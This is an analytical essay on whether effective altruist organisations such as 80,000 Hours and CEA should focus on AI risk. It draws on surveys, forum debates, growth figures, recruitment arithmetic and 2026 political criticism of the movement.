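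Rethink Priorities ran a supplement to the 2022 EA Survey from December 2023 to January 2024. It included a question close to this one, asking whether people would still have got involved if the community had not been significantly engaged with the causes that interested them most at the time. Of those who answered, 57.2% thought they at least probably would have, and 31.5% thought it more likely that they would not.

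So particular causes may have been essential to drawing in nearly a third of respondents. This doesn't show that anyone deceived them, and AI may have been the cause that attracted some of them. The 57.2% figure doesn't disprove the charge either, since anyone who joined out of concern about poverty, felt tricked and left was unlikely to be among the roughly 600 respondents. Gleiberman believes that many of those who resisted the emphasis on AI have drifted away since 2018. A better test would follow newcomers from their first meeting, including those who leave, and compare groups that mention AI at the start with groups that bring it up later.

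### Stating the risk first

One possible remedy is to tell newcomers about AI straight away. Neel Nanda suggested this in *Simplify EA Pitches to “Holy Shit, X-Risk”* (2022), shortly after joining Anthropic. He thought introductions to EA spent too long on the moral philosophy of future generations, and that two claims would be enough: AI has at least a 1% chance of causing human extinction within his lifetime, and biological threats such as engineered pandemics have at least a 0.1% chance. Someone who believes either claim has a reason to act, whatever they think about people in the distant future.

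Nanda wanted to make the pitch more persuasive, since every extra premise is another chance to lose the listener. He had run introductory courses, and suspected that many people who called themselves longtermists still had doubts and were deferring to what they took to be the consensus. Another commenter had the opposite impression, that participants accepted the philosophy easily but were less sure about the size of the risks. Whichever is right, listeners won't discover a hidden priority later if the pitch opens with extinction.

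The main objection in the comments was that the post also leaves out much of EA. One commenter said it treated work on AI or pandemics as the movement's conclusion, which left many members "out in the cold", and skipped much of the reasoning behind that conclusion. A problem can be enormous even if nobody has a good plan to reduce it, and some safety research might make things worse. Nanda called the criticism fair. He replied that most people who write these pitches already want to produce more longtermists, and that he would be happy to mention global health and animal welfare briefly. The commenter did not want the rest of the community reduced to "a footnote".

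Another commenter tested whether the case works without longtermism, assuming that $100 billion would lower the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points. Over seven generations of 8 billion people, that would save 56 million lives on average, at about $1,800 each, compared with roughly $4,500 for a malaria programme. If only the 8 billion people alive now are counted, each life would cost $12,500, and the malaria programme would save lives more cheaply. Others in the thread thought $10 billion would be enough, which would cut the $12,500 figure to $1,250. So a newcomer who cares mainly about people alive today would need to see the cost estimates before changing career, and these were little more than guesses.

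Nanda also saw a risk that the movement would stop looking for better causes. If early EA had simply told people to fight global poverty, it might never have taken up AI, and a movement built around AI could miss the next important problem. He accepted that risk for introductory material, but wanted people to learn how to compare causes once they were involved.

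## Whether effective altruist organisations should turn to AI

Stating the risk first changes what newcomers hear. An organisation can go further and put most of its staff time into AI. 80,000 Hours decided to do this in 2025, while CEA decided against it.

### Two decisions

80,000 Hours announced in March 2025 that it would put its new effort into the transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. It thought companies could plausibly build AGI by 2030 and that few people were working on the risks. Laws and norms were also still unsettled, so anyone who entered the field soon could help to shape them.

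80,000 Hours had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, and its advisers already favoured people interested in AI. The shift to AI therefore mainly affected its articles and podcast. Listing an extra job in global health takes little work, but a writer who spends a month on nuclear policy can't spend that month on AI. The job board continued to list jobs in other causes, but with a higher bar for inclusion, and old articles stayed online. New articles would have to help AI go better, though they could still cover pandemics where AI makes them more likely.

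Until January 2026, 80,000 Hours' *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* referred to AGI by 2030, but it now refers to AGI within the next decade. The organisation thinks AGI is more likely to arrive in 2030–2035 than before 2030, but gives each period a probability of less than half.

A commenter called Rocky liked the new direction but wanted it launched under a new name. 80,000 Hours had spent thirteen years building up its advice, its search rankings and people's trust, and Rocky doubted that smaller projects could replace it soon. Rocky also argued that if transformative AI is five years away, experts on nuclear war and pandemics need to be doing their best work now, whether or not they believe the forecast.

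80,000 Hours replied that it had considered a separate website and might still build one. But it had to decide what to do with its existing staff and site, and it wanted to be honest that the site did not reflect how urgent it thought AI was. Honesty is a good answer to the complaint of concealment, but it only requires an organisation to state its ranking, which 80,000 Hours had done for nine years. The shortage of writers, rather than honesty, justifies the decision to stop researching other careers.

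CEA had committed itself to the principles-first policy seven months earlier. Robinson gave three main arguments for it:

- Some people ask how to do more good with their careers or donations before they care about any particular cause, and outreach about AI alone might never catch their attention.
- A community that keeps comparing causes can change direction. He thought one devoted purely to making AI safe would cope less well with later problems, such as how to govern a world that has AGI or whether digital minds can suffer.
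- People in different causes learn from each other. AI safety advocates have asked animal welfare campaigners how to get companies to adopt voluntary standards.

He also conceded that specialists build expertise and relationships that generalists lack, that some causes may be much more important than others, and that a scandal in AI safety can damage animal charities that share the EA name. He saw merit in complaints about echo chambers and conflicts of interest, and acknowledged the worry that some followers take "do the most good" to unhealthy extremes.

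Robinson wanted the movement to have both his approach and work to build up a single field, and he didn't claim that his was much better. The two decisions are therefore less opposed than they look. 80,000 Hours named CEA as one of the organisations that would keep building the wider community, and CEA's chief of staff replied that its policy hadn't changed and that it would help fill the gaps. In their strategy for 2025 and 2026, Zach and Oscar ruled out "becoming an AI org" and chose instead to enlarge the community, repair EA's reputation and find more funders.

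This division of labour leaves a gap in careers research, because CEA runs events and groups but doesn't research careers as 80,000 Hours did. Smaller organisations such as Probably Good and Animal Advocacy Careers fill part of this gap with their own career advice.

### The multiplier argument

The team at Coefficient Giving that funds both organisations gave away more than $150 million in 2025 and now focuses mostly on AI. Asya Bergal, who works there, thinks too few people want to do this kind of recruiting and training. She starts from the "multiplier" argument. If you spend a short time getting an equally talented friend to do AI safety research for the rest of their career, instead of spending that time on the research yourself, you gain nearly a whole extra career and so almost double what you achieve.

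The argument depends on how valuable your own work would have been and how easily you can persuade people as able as you. Bergal's evidence on persuasion comes from the career surveys and stories of people who changed direction after a workshop or a student group. Neither shows how many attempts fail, which the calculation has to include.

Suppose a researcher gives up one year to recruit a student, who then trains for three years before contributing. (William MacAskill uses three years as a rough figure for most university group members.) The table shows how likely the attempt must be to succeed, counting only recruits who would not have entered the field anyway:

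| Years in which the work still matters | Years gained from one recruit | Chance of success needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 36 | about 3% |
| 10 | 6 | about 17% |
| 5 | 1 | 100% |

The belief that AGI is close is the main reason for turning to AI, but it also weakens the case for recruiting beginners. It weakens the case for recruiting experienced people much less, because they need little training. 80,000 Hours' plan to do more headhunting fits this reasoning.

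Bergal admits that she has no rigorous way to compare recruitment with the direct work it displaces. She thinks many of the latest hires at organisations such as RAND, METR and Anthropic's safety teams could found a leading recruitment or training organisation, or join one early, and would do more good there. She put this to Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, which does technical safety research. He didn't know how many of them had the ability, but thought that those who did should strongly consider it.

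Shlegeris compared Redwood with MATS, the research training programme, as two philosophies for getting more safety research done, and thought it very unclear which was better. MATS seemed to him at least competitive, and he thought any rule of thumb that would have led people not to work there early on had turned out badly. He also encourages Redwood's own staff to spend some time on recruitment and training. Bergal, who chose whom to quote, funds this kind of work, but Shlegeris had less reason to overstate its value because Redwood needs the same sort of people.

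Recruitment can also do harm. Bergal says it can misrepresent the ideas, alienate people who might have been sympathetic and give influence to people who make things worse, and she mentions Sam Bankman-Fried. She still thinks the benefits have been substantially larger than the harms.

### EA groups and AI safety groups

Even if the multiplier works, it works best for whoever recruits able people most effectively, which need not be an EA organisation. A former leader of Stanford's EA group, who then helped to set up an AI safety group at MIT, compared the two kinds of group in *AI Safety Field Building vs. EA CB* (2023), where "CB" means community building. With similar levels of outreach, the AI safety programmes at MIT received about five times as many applications as the EA ones. They attracted around two dozen students who had excelled in international competitions or had significant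 research experience, while very few such students came to EA events. Professors and graduate students were more interested too.

The organiser thought this was partly because of the name. Someone who likes machine learning has an obvious reason to attend a talk about AI, and many people who work full-time on AI risk aren't mainly motivated by concern for future generations.

These application numbers came from one year at a technical university, soon after the FTX scandal and during a surge of interest in AI. The organiser noted that many of the people likely to do the most good had joined EA first and switched to AI later, and might never have joined an AI group. One commenter had also seen strong interest in AI safety at Carnegie Mellon, but very few people there came to both EA and AI safety events. If that is typical, a university that replaces its EA group with an AI group will reach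 more engineers but lose most of the people the EA group would have attracted.

Some recruits may also end up making AI more powerful instead of safer. Commenters knew of people who had been through AI safety programmes and then took ordinary AI development jobs because they were unable or unwilling to find safety work. One guessed that the programmes still produced 10 to 50 times as much safety research as research that makes AI more powerful. Another thought this was too optimistic, but none of the commenters had data.

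In 2025, one EA Forum writer raised a different worry, that "AI safety" could replace the goal it was supposed to serve. The writer had met impressive graduates of an introductory AI course who seemed unaware of existential risk. The course's main summary of the dangers covered discrimination, copyright and faulty self-driving cars before any catastrophic risks. Those problems are real, but EA funders didn't take up AI to solve them.

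The same writer was not convinced by the argument from candour, because organisers can be open about having always hoped for AI careers and still have been wrong to hope for them. If a student is exceptionally well suited to animal welfare work, a programme trying to do the most good should want her to discover that. The writer had only anecdotes as evidence and did not think the movement was in crisis yet.

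Members who work on other causes might also leave. In a discussion of the *Relationship between EA Community and AI safety*, one commenter described global health workers at EA Global who were no longer sure they belonged there. They have plenty of alternatives outside EA. By the commenter's estimate, EA spent $400 million on global health in 2021, when the world spent nearly $70 billion on development assistance for health.

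Such departures could lead to more. Another commenter applied to their first EA Global only after the organisers estimated that about 10% of attendees would work on global health, and would have doubted that the trip was worthwhile if the estimate had been 5%. Each person who leaves makes the conference slightly less useful to others working on the same cause, so a modest change in emphasis could eventually lead all of them to stop attending.

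### MacAskill's third position

By October 2025 MacAskill was hearing two opinions about EA's future. Some people in AI safety saw EA as a "legacy movement" that had pointed them to the right problem and could now fade away. Others wanted it to return to global health, animal welfare and effective giving. He rejected both and proposed that EA help make the transition to a society with AGI go well.

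MacAskill's proposal covers much more than AI safety as people usually understand it. Even if engineers can make AI systems do what their owners want, a small group could use those systems to seize power. He wanted people to work on preventing that, and on how AI might distort public debate, what character AI systems should have, whether they deserve moral consideration and who should govern space. He suggested that such topics take up 30% or more of EA's teaching material. He also suggested that about 15% of members might work mainly on them for now, rising to 30% or more, while others continued with global health, animals, pandemics and AI safety.

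He thought these problems were badly neglected. Technical AI safety already has fellowships, and some employers offer new researchers packages worth around $1 million a year, but almost nobody trains people to prevent an AI-assisted coup. He also argued that a student who joined a group in 2025 would start contributing to AI safety in 2028 at the earliest, which might be too late if AGI arrives quickly, while questions about power and rights would still matter after AGI arrived.

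The plan's weakness is that few organisations could employ these people yet. MacAskill expected most of them to follow other careers at first and switch later. He also accepted that AI safety groups were benefiting from a boom that an EA group would miss out on, so he wanted universities to have both kinds of group where possible, with some shared events.

MacAskill supports the principles-first policy, but he worries that it can become an excuse for promoting the same old causes. He compared EA to Y Combinator, an investor that will back start-ups in any industry but has recently backed mostly AI companies. Robinson had already named two of MacAskill's topics, digital minds and governance after AGI, as problems that a narrow AI safety community would miss. The two men therefore agree about why breadth matters, but MacAskill wants the teaching to change more and sooner than Robinson does.

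One reader objected that a movement can do a lot of good without constant new ideas. The reader pointed out that GiveWell had just raised $310 million in a year, excluding its largest donor, and argued that people who keep changing fields lose the expertise they have built up. MacAskill replied that EA is about whether its members are doing the *most* good, and that a movement with the wrong priorities could lose a large part of its potential impact.

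### Growth and what it measures

The idea that EA is withering became harder to defend in 2025. CEA's growth of 20–25% that year broke down by level of engagement as follows:

| Level of engagement | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Exploring EA | 47,000 | 58,000 |
| Actively engaged | 8,000 | 10,000 |
| Starting to take substantial action | 3,900 | 4,900 |
| Making significant contributions | about 2,250 | about 2,700 |

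The last row counts recent participants in recognisably high-impact jobs, so it leaves out people who mainly give money. CEA estimated the figure for the end of 2025 because a data supplier had problems. Growth varied between programmes. Attendance at the EA Summits rose from 409 to 1,095, but the number of people who logged in to the EA Forum rose by only 1%.

These figures show that a multi-cause organisation can still attract people, but not whether its range of causes attracted them or how many went on to work on AI. CEA is still building the team meant to measure career changes and donations.

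Sarah Cheng, who ran the Forum until she left CEA for 80,000 Hours in 2026, was proud that her team had met the growth targets but had mixed feelings about them. She divides effective altruism into figuring out how to do the most good and putting the answer into practice. She thinks growth serves the second part, and she isn't convinced that the first is healthy.

CEA measures growth in talent through careers, but the Forum's usefulness depends on the quality of its discussion. Cheng wanted moderators to reject more weak posts, which would reduce the number of people posting, at least at first. She preferred a smaller, healthier Forum to a larger one that resembles the rest of the internet. MacAskill had a similar view of the whole movement. Because recruitment takes years to produce results, he thought EA could gain more for now by improving how it uses the people and money it already has.

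CEA planned to spend 2026 preparing for much faster growth from 2027. Based on conversations with colleagues, Cheng also expects the strategy from 2027 to start covering the "figure out" half. She expects CEA to make sure somebody keeps asking the question, rather than do the research itself. If she is right, CEA will move further from 80,000 Hours, which has largely settled on its answer.

### Recruiting under a contested name

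CEA is trying to grow a movement that the US government now attacks by name. In September 2026, the Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and the Pentagon's research chief, Emil Michael, called the movement's ideology "dangerous". *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) attributed the hostility to the administration's opposition to AI regulation. EA is closely associated with warnings about human extinction, so discrediting EA is a way to discredit those warnings.

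The campaign doesn't seem to have worked so far. Nolan and Forlini cite a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity, and they report that hostility to AI has grown since the campaign began. People had other reasons to worry, so this doesn't prove that the attacks backfired, but it means recruiters can find many people who fear AI and have no attachment to EA. An AI safety group can approach them without having to defend the EA name, which could be a particular handicap with students who hope to work for the federal government.

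Dropping the name would give only limited protection. In *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, an article in the student newspaper *The Stanford Review*, Wang (2026) accused EA supporters of a premeditated campaign for a government-mandated slowdown and described a network of charities, research groups and political committees. Critics can trace funding and personal connections whatever an organisation calls itself, and a group that had quietly changed its name would look as if it had something to hide. Separating AI work more clearly from the other causes might do more to help those causes, since a malaria charity gains nothing from a fight over AI policy.

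Williams (2026) criticises EA from the opposite direction in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, arguing that it is too entangled with AI companies and too willing to let AI inherit the future, and that "humanists" should lead instead. Personal ties to these companies are easy to find. For example, in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) described his move from CEA's main funder to a job helping to design the character of Anthropic's AI model, Claude.

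In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) made a related complaint about the organisations that test AI systems. Twelve of them belong to a forum that calls for independent evaluators, but he argued that many developed with EA funding and share personnel with the AI industry. One of his examples is Guidelight's chief executive, who previously advised OpenAI on policy and ran an AI programme at a philanthropic organisation.

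These ties don't show that the companies invented the danger. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without company affiliations, in which over half gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. This is a good reply to people who think the warnings are marketing, but it doesn't answer Williams, because the danger can be real even if the people warning about it are too close to the companies to oppose them.

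EA members disagree about whether their organisations should turn to AI. One supporter of a pause in AI development publicly dismissed everyone trying to influence AI companies from within. A reader who had given $30,000 to the campaign group PauseAI objected that this was unfair to members like him.

For recruiters, the movement's ties to the AI industry are a harder problem than the government's insults, because a turn to AI would probably strengthen those ties. More of the movement's success stories would be employees of the companies it wants to restrain, and students who want to oppose those companies would have more reason to stay away. Recruiters could at least tell students which employers and funders have a stake in the advice. Students would also need a way to judge when to refuse a job or leave one. When 80,000 Hours explained why EA principles still mattered after its change of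 strategy, it gave work at an AI company as an example of a job where people can accidentally do a lot of harm.
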